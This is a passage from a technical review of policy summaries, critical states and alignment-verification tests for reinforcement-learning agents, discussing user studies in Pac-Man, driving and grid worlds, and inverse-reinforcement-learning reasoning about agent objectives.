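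Experience with a robot seems to change when people step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels and to give it a new destination when it got into difficulty. Everyone watched the same recordings, in which the robot got stuck at a planned point. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the five with a lot. Jiang and colleagues explain that people who knew the robot gave it more time to solve its own problems. A summary might give a novice some of that knowledge more quickly, but the study did not test one, and the experienced operators also knew more about robots in general.

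Researchers who collect human interventions to train robots already show people some of the robot's behaviour before they supervise it. In the user study for *MILE* (2025), a method that learns from when and how people intervene, each participant first watched three runs of a real robot. The runs were meant to show participants what the robot could do, and the researchers did not compare different ways of choosing the runs.

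The robot can also make part of the decision. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, describes ThriftyDAgger, a method in which the robot asks for help when its situation is unfamiliar or seems likely to end in failure, within a limit on how often it may ask. The person then doesn't have to watch constantly or remember which states the summary contained. But a car that drove through thousands of red lights in training without any penalty would classify the next one as familiar and unlikely to end in failure, so it would not ask for help in the state where, under the 2018 rule, the person most needs to step in.

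HG-DAgger, another method in the survey, partly avoids this problem by relying on the driver to take over whenever the car seems unsafe. The driver's corrections become training examples. The method also uses the states in which the driver took over to set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty, so that the trained car can flag similar states. The driver still has to notice the first few unsafe situations without help.

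## Telling agents apart from their highlights

Choosing the best of several agents is easier than judging whether any of them deserves trust. User studies of highlight summaries have mostly tested some version of the easier task. Participants pick the stronger of two agents, work out what an agent is trying to do, or match a summary to the agent it came from.

### Three Pac-Man players of known strength

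Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man for different lengths of time, so that they knew how the agents ranked. An ordinary pellet is worth 10 points and a power pellet 50. Eating a power pellet also lets Pac-Man briefly eat the ghosts, at 200 points each. The agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points.

Participants saw two agents' summaries side by side, made by the same method, and chose the agent they would like to play on their behalf. They earned $1.50 for taking part and 10 cents for every correct choice. Each person made nine choices in random order, one for each combination of three agent pairs and three methods.

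| Pair (practice games) | Average scores | Lead of the better agent | Expected difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 400 | 2,262 and 2,732 | 21% | High |
| 400 and 2,000 | 2,732 and 3,826 | 40% | Medium |
| 200 and 2,000 | 2,262 and 3,826 | 69% | Low |

The first experiment, with 40 people from Mechanical Turk, compared HIGHLIGHTS with two baselines. HIGHLIGHTS picks clips around the states with the widest gaps in value between the best and worst actions. One baseline showed the agent's first five clips, which is roughly what people see if they watch an agent until they run out of time. The other showed five clips drawn at random. The second experiment, with 48 new people, dropped the first-clips baseline and added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant that keeps the clips different from one another.

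Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5. An odds ratio of 2 would double those odds to 3, which means being right 75% of the time. The last column of the table applies each odds ratio to an invented starting accuracy of 60%.

| Experiment | Summary | Compared with | Odds ratio | Success rate if the other summary gave 60% |
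|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HIGHLIGHTS | First clips | 12.09 | 95% |
| 1 | HIGHLIGHTS | Random clips | 2.38 | 78% |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS | Random clips | 3.06 | 82% |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Random clips | 5.15 | 89% |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS, hardest pair only | 4.2 | 86% |

The largest number in the table is due in large part to a poor baseline, the first clips. These were especially misleading for the pair of agents that should have been easiest to tell apart, because the best agent took more risks early in the game. One participant wrote that it "made some risky turns which will end his play". Anyone who watches a new agent for only a minute could make the same mistake, but random clips are a fairer test of whether the scoring adds anything.

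In the first experiment, highlights were significantly better than random clips only for telling apart the two stronger agents. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the weakest and strongest were easy to tell apart even with random clips. In the second experiment, highlights had the advantage for all three pairs, as they did when the data from both experiments were combined.

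HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat the basic version only for the hardest pair of agents (p = 0.007). Part of that lead came from the basic version doing worse on this pair than it had in the first experiment. The difference was still significant when Amir and Amir added the basic version's data from that experiment.

### Judging a player by who gets caught

Participants also explained their choices. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, people comparing the two weaker agents often mentioned that a ghost caught the weaker agent in one clip, or that the stronger one had eaten ghosts. With basic highlights, people comparing the easier pairs usually named particular skills, such as eating ghosts for points. Those who saw random clips relied more on general impressions of how the agent played, except when comparing the easiest pair.

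Seeing an agent get caught is evidence about its skill, but five clips are a small sample. Suppose every clip shows a dangerous moment, and the weaker agent gets caught in 60% of such moments and the stronger one in 40%. A viewer who counts captures in five clips of each agent would see more captures of the weaker agent 63% of the time, more of the stronger agent 17% of the time, and a tie 20% of the time. If the viewer guesses when there is a tie, they would correctly identify the stronger agent about 73% of the time.

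This luck does not average out over the participants in an experiment. Only the random summaries seem to have varied from person to person, so everyone who judged an agent by its highlights watched the same video of it. Testing forty-eight people can show quite precisely how well a particular pair of videos works, but it gives much weaker evidence of how well the algorithm would do with another pair of agents, or even with the same agents after fifty new games.

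Each clip ends ten states after its key state, so a chase that ends in a capture fifteen states after the key state looks like an escape. Amir and Amir recognise that people may give single events too much or too little weight.

Participants also compared two summaries of the same agent and rated which was more helpful, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. In the first experiment, the median rating favoured HIGHLIGHTS, at 6 against the first clips and 5 against random clips, but the preference was significant only for the best agent. A weak agent has few skills to show, so its summaries differ less. Amir and Amir's second explanation is that the weaker agents had less accurate Q-values and therefore chose worse highlights.

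### Confidence that does not follow accuracy

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether their choices were right. For the middle pair in the first experiment, they chose better with highlights than with random clips but felt no more confident. In the second experiment they again chose better with highlights, but their confidence did not differ. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made people more confident than the basic version did for both the hardest and easiest pairs, but made them significantly more accurate only for the hardest.

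Amir and Amir think people may feel confident after a short summary because they do not know what it left out. This is a problem for designers who test summaries by asking users how sure or satisfied they are. It also makes a user's feeling of having seen enough weak evidence that the summary was long enough.

### Adding a map of what the agent looks at

Clips show what an agent does but not why, so Huber and colleagues tested whether laying saliency maps over the clips helped people understand the agents better. They used the Atari version of the game, and their agents learned from the pixels on the screen.

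Each agent had trained for five million steps, but with a different reward. One received the ordinary game rewards, one was rewarded only for eating power pellets, and one received the ordinary rewards plus a penalty of 100 for being caught. The agents therefore had different goals.

Huber and colleagues changed HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to score a state by the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, instead of the best and worst. The Atari game accepts nine joystick commands, some of which do the same thing, and two of the three agents clearly neglected some of them. An agent that rarely tries a command learns little about it, so that command's Q-value can be arbitrarily low, which makes the best-to-worst gap unreliable.

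This change solves one problem but can create another. If "left" and "up-left" have the same effect and the agent has learned the value of both, the two best Q-values are equal whenever moving left is best, so the state scores zero even if every other action is much worse. A single disastrous action also has no influence on the score. For the three example car states from earlier, the score would be 0 at the barrier, 8 behind the braking vehicle and 1 on the empty road, so the barrier would rank last.

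The maps came from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the network's Q-value for an action and divides it among the units of the layer below, according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, and at every layer the shares add up to the original Q-value. Huber and colleagues used green to mark the pixels with large shares.

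The researchers assigned 133 people from Mechanical Turk to one of four groups, who saw either random clips or highlights, with or without the green maps. Participants first studied each agent alone, described its strategy and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it, such as power pellets or ghosts. Two of the researchers wrote down the right answers beforehand, and participants gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones. Participants then saw the agents in pairs and chose one to play for them, with a bonus for picking the one that scored more points.

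| What people saw | Correct choices between agents | Average score for picking objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random clips with maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Highlights | 70% | 2.50 |
| Highlights with maps | 71% | 2.55 |

People who saw random clips did little better at choosing between agents than the 50% expected from guessing. Without maps, people who saw highlights did better than those who saw random clips, both at choosing between agents (p = 0.014) and at picking objects (p = 0.008). With maps, people picked objects much better from highlights than from random clips (p = 0.00003), but their choices between agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.18).

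The maps made no significant difference in either task. They may have helped people choose between agents after seeing random clips (p = 0.062), and describe an agent's strategy in their own words after seeing highlights (p = 0.088). In those descriptions, people with maps more often noticed that the agents responded mainly to what was close to Pac-Man. The highlights had more effect on whether people recognised the agent's goals, such as going after power pellets.

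Most participants did not mention the maps when they explained their answers. Some found them hard to follow in a video, and others misread them. In pilot studies, people thought an agent whose attention wandered across the screen was considering more information, when it had not learned what was important. Nineteen participants had taken a course in AI or done research in it. Of these, the ones who saw maps were better at choosing between agents than the ones who did not, but each group had only four or five people, so the evidence is weak. The maps also did not distinguish between certain actions, so a viewer could see what the agent was looking at without learning why it turned left rather than right.

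### Splitting the Q-value into its rewards

A more direct way to show what an agent wants is to take apart the number that determines its choice. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained networks that estimate a separate Q-value for each kind of reward c. The agent adds them up and takes the action with the highest total:

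Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

Two agents can then take the same action for visibly different reasons. Suppose two cars both move one lane to the right, and the Q-value of this move breaks down as follows.

| Source of expected reward | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right-hand lane | 8 | 1 |
| Changing lanes | 1 | 8 |
| Speeding up | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

A clip of the move looks the same for both cars, but a bar chart of the parts shows that the first car will probably stay in the right-hand lane and the second will soon change lanes again.

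Septon and colleagues tested the charts on a simulated highway and on Atari Pac-Man. They trained four highway cars with different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping right. The car called Fast and Furious, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. Any car that crashed lost 3 points, and the episode ended. They also trained three Pac-Man agents that favoured ordinary pellets, power pellets or edible ghosts.

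As in the saliency study, participants fell into four groups. They saw either highlights or randomly sampled states, in which common situations came up most often, with or without the charts. People without charts watched short videos, while people with charts saw a still picture of each state. For each pair of rewards, participants then said which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. Each environment had 164 participants, and 127 for the highway and 159 for Pac-Man remained after checks on attention and speed.

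The charts improved people's answers in both environments, whichever states they accompanied (p < 0.02 on the highway and p < 0.001 in Pac-Man), even though people with charts did not see the movement that a video shows.

The choice of states mattered less. Without charts, people identified a Pac-Man agent's priorities better from highlights than from common states (p = 0.002), but highlights gave no such advantage on the highway. With charts, highlights made no significant difference overall in either environment.

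Septon and colleagues suggest that the highway leaves little room for agents to behave differently. The reward scheme points to a more specific explanation. A crash directly deducts only 3 points, but the car also loses everything it would have earned in the rest of the episode, which can last 80 steps. For all four cars, the widest gaps between Q-values therefore probably occur near crashes, which they all try to avoid. Their different preferences show on a clear road, where one car weaves and another keeps right. In Pac-Man, by contrast, a chance to eat a ghost or a power pellet is an important moment, and agents with different preferences will use it differently.

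Highlights chosen by a gap score are of limited use because they leave out states such as an empty road, which may be the best place to see a car's driving style.

The highlights seemed to help with a close comparison in two cases. The table gives the share of people who recognised that Fast and Furious preferred speeding up to changing lanes, and that the ghost-hunting Pac-Man preferred edible ghosts to ordinary pellets.

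| What people saw | Speed over lane changes | Ghosts over pellets |
|---|---|---|
| Common states | 18% | 12% |
| Highlights | 26% | 30% |
| Common states with charts | 44% | 20% |
| Highlights with charts | 55% | 31% |

Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Only the two groups with charts did better than that for the car, and no group did for Pac-Man. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap. Septon and colleagues present these cases as a sign that the combination can help when preferences are close, but most viewers answered the Pac-Man question wrongly.

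The charts' success should also be discounted somewhat because, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, the charts may have suited the task too well. The task was to identify which reward an agent values more, and the charts show this directly. In Pac-Man, the researchers also decided on the right answers partly by looking at the agents' Q-values, which are the numbers in the charts, and partly by watching several games. They could not rely on the reward settings alone, because ordinary pellets are so common that an agent can focus on them even when each is worth little.

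People shown charts gave better answers than people shown videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied. Along with the 2018 Pac-Man results, this is a good reason to score people's answers rather than rely on what they say about the summaries.

### A written account instead of clips

Viewers' preference was much stronger when Admoni and colleagues compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos with accounts written by a language model. Their user study used three agents in the locked-door grid world. The first could see a wide area and succeeded 93% of the time, the second could see only the nearest squares and succeeded 77%, and the third moved at random and never succeeded. The language model wrote each account from descriptions of 50 episodes, while the highlights came from 300 episodes.

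The 192 participants watched two minutes of one agent's ordinary behaviour, then saw a written account and a highlight video of the same agent. They rated each for qualities such as clarity and completeness, and the text scored higher on every quality. About three-quarters preferred the text overall. The average preference was 5.97 on a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 was most in favour of the text.

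In the second task, each participant saw only one kind of summary and had to match it to one of three 20-second videos of different agents, once for each agent. Both groups did better than guessing, and neither kind of summary was significantly better than the other. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, reports odds ratios of 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39 for the three questions, with p-values of 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39. The ratios fall on both sides of 1, so neither kind of summary was consistently ahead.

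These results do not show that the formats are equally good, because a moderate difference could have gone undetected. For example, if 90% of one group and 84% of the other answered correctly, the odds ratio would be 0.58. The design may also have reduced the difference between the formats, because every participant had already watched two minutes of either the wide-sighted or the short-sighted agent, along with both kinds of summary of it, before seeing that agent again in the matching task.

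For the short-sighted agent, people given the text were more confident than people given the video (p = 0.0008), but they were not significantly more accurate.

People liked that the text interpreted the agent's behaviour for them. One participant said the agent sometimes seemed to turn at random corners and that the summary explained why. But the language model had only descriptions of what the agent observed and did, and the rewards it received, so any reason in the summary was inferred from behaviour, as a viewer's own would be. The model's inference may be better, since it drew on many more episodes than a viewer could watch, but a viewer who thinks it is based on the agent's inner workings will trust it too much.

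Admoni and colleagues checked the accounts against the judgement of graduate students who research reinforcement learning. With partial agreement counted as half, the students supported 84% of the points the model made, and the model's accounts covered 84% of the points the students made. An account with ten points would contain, on average, between one and two that an expert would not fully accept, and the text does not mark which ones. The latest version extends this check to Crafter, a more complex survival game, but the user study still covers only the three agents in the grid world, so the comparison between text and video rests on a task that is easy to describe in words.

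### Better than the other agent, or good enough

Amir and Amir asked people which of two agents was better. Huber and colleagues asked the same question, and also what each agent was pursuing. Septon and colleagues asked about the agents' priorities, and Admoni and colleagues asked which agent a summary belonged to. None of these four studies asked people to decide whether an agent was acceptable.

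Huber and colleagues describe the choice between two agents as a measure of appropriate trust, because people should choose the agent that deserves more of it. The choice measures only relative trust, since a passenger can correctly pick the safer of two cars when both are dangerous.

A person can also rank agents correctly but misjudge which ones are acceptable, because an error that applies equally to all agents cancels out in comparisons. Suppose someone needs an agent that scores at least 3,000 points, and the highlights make every agent look 800 points better than it is. The three agents of 2018 would appear to score 3,062, 3,532 and 4,626. This viewer would rank them correctly and earn the full bonus in Amir and Amir's experiment, but would accept all three, although only one actually scores at least 3,000.

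There is reason to expect such errors because highlights don't show how often the moments in them occur. A viewer who sees five narrow escapes may think a careful agent is reckless, or may overrate a clumsy one after seeing five clever captures. If the error is about as large for each agent, people may still rank the agents correctly, but it can affect a decision about whether to accept one of them.

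The comparison task also doesn't require clips if the agents' scores are known. Outside an experiment, a person could choose between two Pac-Man players by looking up their average scores. Choosing correctly therefore shows only that a summary conveys some of the information in the average. The questions about goals and priorities begin to test whether it conveys anything more. Amir and Amir suggest building summaries for comparison from the agents' disagreements, and *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) does so with a measure of how far the agents diverge.

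The Pong study by Huang and colleagues comes closer to an acceptance decision, because viewers had to say whether they would deploy the policy. But the study set no standard for how good a policy had to be, so their answers could not be marked right or wrong.

A proper test would set a standard in advance, show people one agent at a time, and pay them for accepting the agents that meet the standard and rejecting the rest. It would include many agents, some of which narrowly fail, and a group of people who see only the average score. It would count wrong acceptances separately from wrong rejections, since someone who rejects everything never accepts a bad agent.

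*Assessing Policy Updates* moves some way in this direction.

Participants in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) gave feedback to an agent that collected coloured balls in a grid world with lava, then assessed its updated policy. They saw the reward to judge it by, whereas people choosing a Pac-Man player by its highlights had no stated standard.

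## What critical states reveal about an agent's objective

A chart that splits an agent's Q-values by type of reward shows a viewer what the agent is trying to achieve, but only if the agent's training allows the split. A viewer who has only clips must infer the agent's objective from its choices. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, provides a way to calculate how much an observer can learn from each choice. A choice between actions with very different values often reveals little about how the agent weighs one goal against another.

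### What one choice rules out

The calculation assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable things about a state. A car's features might be the progress it makes and the clearance it keeps from other vehicles. If φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights, the reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), which means each feature times its weight, added up. The weights are the agent's objective. Since a Q-value is a discounted total of rewards, it is a weighted sum too:

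Q(s, a) = w·μ(s, a).

Here μ(s, a) is the total of each feature, discounted, that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Suppose the agent always takes its highest-valued action. If it picks a when it could have picked b, then Q(s, a) is at least as high as Q(s, b), and so

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit this result to Ng and Russell (2000). If the weights are drawn as an arrow from a fixed point, the inequality puts the arrow on one side of a flat boundary through that point. Each choice therefore rules out half of the possible objectives, though earlier choices may already have ruled out some of that half. A viewer can learn only the ratios between the weights, because weights of (1, 2) and (10, 20) satisfy the same inequalities.

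Suppose a car's true weights are 1 for progress and 2 for clearance. The table lists five choices it might make. Each feature difference is the progress or clearance from the chosen action minus that from the rejected action.

| Difference in progress | Difference in clearance | Gap in Q-value | What the choice shows about the clearance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 8 | At most 10 times the progress weight |
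| 2.1 | −1 | 0.1 | At most 2.1 times the progress weight |
| −1 | 5 | 9 | At least 0.2 times the progress weight |
| −1.9 | 1 | 0.1 | At least 1.9 times the progress weight |
| 210 | −100 | 10 | At most 2.1 times the progress weight |

In the top row, the car gives up one unit of clearance for ten of progress, so the gap is 10 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 8. A viewer who doesn't know the weights learns from this choice only that 10w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0. Together, the choices with gaps of 8 and 9 show only that the clearance weight is between 0.2 and 10 times the progress weight. The two choices with gaps of 0.1 place it between 1.9 and 2.1 times, so close calls reveal the trade-off more precisely, even though large gaps show stronger preferences.

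The bottom row is an exception. It has the widest gap in the table but gives the same limit as the close call in the second row, because both features change a hundred times as much. The tightness of the limit depends on the gap divided by the size of the feature difference, which is about 0.8 in the top row and 0.04 in both the second and bottom rows. So a critical state can tightly limit a trade-off even if a great deal is at stake on both sides, as when a car must either squeeze between two lorries or miss its exit and drive a long way round. The scores used to pick critical states don't divide by the feature difference, so they rank such a state alongside one where a single action is plainly disastrous.

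The best actions in a critical state can also be close in value. At the barrier described earlier, three of the car's four actions were equally good. Brown and Niekum point out that if an observer sees an agent take two different optimal actions in the same state, each must be worth at least as much as the other, and these two inequalities combine into an equation. A viewer who saw the car both brake and hold its speed at the barrier would learn that the two were worth the same to it.

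### Why close calls can mislead

These inequalities hold only if the agent reliably takes its best action. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives a common model of an agent that doesn't, again the softmax policy, where β is the inverse of the temperature.

At β = 1, with only two actions available, the car picks the better action about 99.97% of the time when the gap is 8, but only 52.5% of the time when the gap is 0.1. In the other 47.5% of cases, a viewer who applied the inequality strictly would wrongly conclude that the clearance weight is at least 2.1 times the progress weight. Errors in the learned Q-values can mislead the viewer in a similar way, because an error of 0.2 in one Q-value can reverse a choice with a small gap, and the car will then make the wrong choice every time.

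A noisy close call still contains some information. Suppose the viewer is deciding between the true weights (1, 2) and the alternative (1, 3). A car with the alternative weights would trade one unit of clearance for 2.1 of progress only 29% of the time, so seeing the trade once raises the odds of the true weights over the alternative by a factor of 1.8. Seeing the choice with a gap of 8 barely changes the odds, because both cars would make it more than 99.9% of the time. However, the wide gap almost never leads the viewer to a false conclusion.

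Watching the same choice many times would help, since the logarithm of the ratio between the two actions' frequencies equals β times the gap. But telling a frequency of 52.5% from an even split with any confidence would take about 1,500 viewings, and a policy summary shows a state once. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the full action probabilities of an agent that chooses this way determine its reward, except for potential-based shaping and changes that leave the average reward of each action the same. An agent that always acts optimally reveals less, because its choices show which action is best but not by how much.

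Researchers who study how machines can learn people's preferences face the same trade-off. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that an observer must see decisions arbitrarily close to the point of indifference to recover a person's preferences exactly, and adds that people probably find these decisions the hardest. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) notes that a robot that picks questions to eliminate as many objectives as possible may ask a person to choose between two equally good options. Both this paper and *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) address the problem by weighing what the robot would learn from a correct answer against the person's ability to give one. A designer choosing clips could similarly prefer trade-offs that are close enough to be informative but not so close that noise determines the outcome.

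### Setting an exam from the tester's own critical states

In the methods described so far, the agent's Q-values determine which states people see. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) instead has the tester compute the critical states from their own reward function, using the best-to-average gap and a threshold t. The goal is a short "driver's test" that a person could give any agent to find out whether it is aligned, defined as acting optimally under that person's reward function. The tester asks the agent what it would do in each critical state and fails it if any answer is not an optimal action. The test needs only the agent's actions, and it includes states that matter to the tester even if the agent has not learned that they matter.

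A simpler test would be to ask the agent for its own critical states and compare them with the tester's list. Brown and colleagues reject this because many different rewards produce the same behaviour, and the gaps grow and shrink with the scale of the rewards. Suppose the tester's weights are (1, 2), the threshold is 5, and the world contains only the choices with gaps of 8 and 0.1. The tester's list then has one state. Agents with weights of (0.5, 1) and (100, 200) would act exactly as an agent with the tester's weights would, but their lists differ. The first has gaps of 4 and 0.05, so its list is empty, and the second has gaps of 800 and 10, so its list has both states.

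Comparing ranks instead of thresholds would not solve the problem. In a world that has only the choices with gaps of 8 and 9, an agent with weights of (1, 1.5) would act exactly as the tester wants. But its gaps would be 8.5 and 6.5, so it would rank the two states in the opposite order.

An aligned agent always passes the exam, but a misaligned one can pass too. If an agent may act at random, no finite number of questions can rule this out. For example, an agent that picks evenly among four actions, when each question has one right answer, passes a five-question exam about once in a thousand attempts.

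Brown and colleagues compared their exam with four other tests. Three of these use a strict version of the inequalities from the start of this section. In every state, the agent's weights must give each action that is optimal for the tester a higher value than each action that is not. Brown and colleagues call the set of weights that meet these conditions the aligned reward polytope. The inequalities have to be strict because weights of zero would satisfy the non-strict versions while giving the agent no reason to prefer any action.

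| Test | What the agent must answer | Result in the grid worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Polytope, weights | What its reward weights are | One question, no errors |
| Polytope, preferences | Which of two routes it prefers | More questions, no errors |
| Polytope, actions | What it would do in the few states whose inequalities are not redundant | Very few questions, some misaligned agents passed |
| Set-cover teaching | What it would do at each step of a few informative routes | More questions than the polytope test of actions, almost no errors |
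| Critical states | What it would do in every state above the threshold | Most questions, accuracy dependent on the threshold |

The set-cover test adapts Brown and Niekum's method for teaching a reward by example. The method collects all the inequalities that the policy implies and looks for the smallest set of routes that covers them. In their grid of six squares, one route shows that grey squares are no better than white ones, but they could be equally bad. A route from the top right corner reveals as much about the reward as the whole policy does, because the agent takes a detour to avoid the grey square.

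Brown and colleagues ran the tests in grid worlds where the agent can move up, down, left or right. For each combination of grid size and number of features, they generated 50 worlds with randomly placed features and a random true reward. They then drew 50 other sets of weights, all scaled to the same length so that one range of thresholds would suit them all, and trained an agent on each. Finally, they counted how many of the misaligned agents passed each test.

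The critical-state exam used a threshold of 0.2, because a lower threshold caught more misaligned agents but required many more questions, and a higher one let significantly more of them pass. Even at 0.2, the exam got longer as the world grew, even with the number of features fixed, whereas the polytope test of actions got longer as the number of features grew. A larger grid has more squares next to something harmful, and each of them counts as critical for the same reason. In one world, where an agent had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, the polytope test had questions about two squares, while the critical-state exam had many redundant questions.

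This comparison is somewhat unfair to critical states. Huang and colleagues' 2018 method grouped similar states and showed one from each group, but the exam used every state above the threshold. Grouping would have shortened the exam, but it might also have let more misaligned agents pass.

The polytope test also drops questions that a critical-state exam keeps. In the car example, if the clearance weight is at most 2.1 times the progress weight, it is also at most 10 times the progress weight. The polytope test would therefore include the close call, where the gap is 0.1, and leave out the choice with a gap of 8. An exam with a threshold of 5 would include the choice with a gap of 8 and leave out the close call. A car with weights of (1, 5) would pass that exam even though it makes the wrong choice in the close call.

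Whether this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. The grid-world experiments counted an agent as misaligned if it ever acted suboptimally, however small the loss. The car with weights of (1, 5) loses only 0.1 by its mistake, and a passenger might not care. But it will make the mistake whenever the choice comes up. If that happens at every step, the discounted loss adds up to 1 when γ is 0.9 and to 100 when γ is 0.999.

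Brown and colleagues also prove that two constructed worlds are enough to test an agent's reward in any number of others. The proof relies entirely on choices between options of nearly equal value. The tester first rescales the rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In a state worth 0.6, the agent can stay or gamble between the best and worst states. An aligned agent stays in the world where the gamble has a 55% chance of reaching the best state, and gambles in the world where the chance is 65%. An agent that chooses correctly in both worlds must value the state at between 0.55 and 0.65. The tester has to see the agent's choice in every state of both worlds, and the proof assumes that the agent never makes a mistake.

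Brown and colleagues ran a pilot study without that assumption, using real human judgements. They built a test for a simulated car from people's preferences between pairs of routes, and varied how large the estimated difference in value had to be for a pair to stay in the test. Dropping the closest pairs made the test more accurate at first, because aligned cars had been failing on them. Dropping more pairs made it less accurate, because misaligned cars began to pass. Accuracy peaked at 72%, compared with 100% for the best tests built from simulated preferences. The 72% is only a rough indication, because the researchers supplied the human judgements themselves. They also decided which cars were aligned by looking at whether one route seemed reasonable, which they call unjustified.

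### What people infer from a robot's path

People watching a robot seem to reason about trade-offs. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people how two simulated robots behave and asked 25 of them to explain their predictions. Of those 25, 15 most often referred to the costs and rewards of things in the environment, and they predicted the robots better than most of the others. Participants also did worse on the robot whose costs and rewards were more finely balanced. Narayan attributes this to the tighter trade-offs, so close calls are hard for people to learn from even when the robot makes no mistakes.

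In *Evaluating Critical Points in Trajectories*, Li, Scalise and colleagues (2017) tested which moments in a robot's path help people understand its preferences. They chose these moments by the shape of the path instead of by Q-values. An inflection point is where the robot changes direction. A compromise point is where it moves onto terrain it prefers less than the terrain next to it, because that gives it a better route overall.

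Li and colleagues showed 90 people from Mechanical Turk 16 maps of a park made of grass and rock, each with a robot's path from left to right. In six maps the robot preferred one terrain, with each square of it costing 1 point and each square of the other costing 10, and in the remaining ten it had no preference. After each map, participants rated how much the robot liked each terrain and drew the path they thought it would take through a new park. Each drawing's score was the cost of the best path divided by the cost of the drawn path, so a perfect drawing scored 1.

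| Changes of direction | Score with no compromise points | Score with four compromise points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

When the robot had a preference, turns helped people predict its path and compromise points made their predictions worse (p < 0.001 for each). Four turns helped no more than two unless the path also had compromise points, in which case the extra turns partly offset the confusion.

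The inequality explains much of this. If a robot goes around a single square of rock and the detour adds two squares of grass, it has chosen three squares of grass over one of rock, so the penalty for rock must be at least three times the penalty for grass. A straight path across grass sets no such limit. A compromise could set an upper limit on the penalty for rock, but only if the robot could have avoided the rock. Li and colleagues describe making compromise points by laying a band of rock across the map from top to bottom. Any robot would have to cross the band, so the crossing is little evidence of its preferences, and a viewer may wrongly conclude that the robot doesn't mind rock.

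People were more confident when the path included compromise points (p = 0.009), although their drawings were worse. Li and colleagues suggest that someone who has never seen the robot cross rock may be unsure what it would do if it had to.

Turns misled people when the robot had no preference between terrains. Average scores fell from 0.99 for a path with no turns and no mixture of terrain chosen to look like a compromise, to 0.83 for a path with four turns between different terrains and such a mixture. When the robot has no preference, a drawing can score below 1 only by being longer than necessary, so people were drawing detours around terrain that the robot had no reason to avoid. The half-space argument allows for a tie between two routes, but people tended to assume that the robot turned for a reason. However, the study seems to have used only one map for each combination of conditions,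 and everyone saw the maps in the same order, so practice or the quirks of particular maps could account for part of the differences.

Viewers learn more from a compromise when they can see the alternative. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives the example of a delivery robot whose objective penalises mud as much as three extra steps. The robot first takes a two-step detour around some mud, so a viewer learns that mud is at least as bad as two steps. It then drives straight through mud that would take four extra steps to avoid, which shows that mud is no worse than four. In both cases, the gap between the two options is only one step.

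Lee and colleagues also question whether people imagine the same alternatives that a Q-value gap measures. In the mud example, the single deviation behind the gap could mean starting a detour and then driving through the mud anyway, which no sensible robot would do. A viewer is more likely to imagine a robot that dislikes mud more and avoids it. Lee and colleagues therefore chose demonstrations that would contradict what a viewer probably believed at that point. In a study with 216 participants, these demonstrations raised the share of correct predictions from 37% to 44% on the hardest tests but lowered it from 90% to 83% on the easiest, and made no significant difference overall.

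An example can also be too subtle for people even if it is enough, in theory, to identify the agent's objective. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) chose examples of a simulated car's driving to teach people its objective. A program that assumed perfect reasoning needed only one example, because every other objective it considered would have produced a slightly different path in that situation. People can't reliably see differences that small. They did better with examples chosen on the assumption that they would confuse similar-looking paths (p = 0.025), although the researchers picked this assumption as the best of five after seeing the results.

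People also overgeneralised. If they saw the car speed up and merge in front of another car but never saw it brake and merge behind, they were worse at recognising when it would merge behind than people who had seen neither. The best set of examples was significantly better than a random set only after examples were added so that every strategy appeared at least once (p = 0.049). If all the critical states in a summary show a car pushing ahead, the designer should therefore look for one where it gives way, even if that state has a lower score.

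## Failures that a summary of critical states leaves out

A designer has to notice that a state is missing from a summary before adding it. This is hard when the states are chosen using the agent's own value estimates, and when they come only from recordings of the agent's behaviour. Even viewers who see the important states can draw the wrong conclusions about how the agent behaves in the others.

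### The agent scores itself

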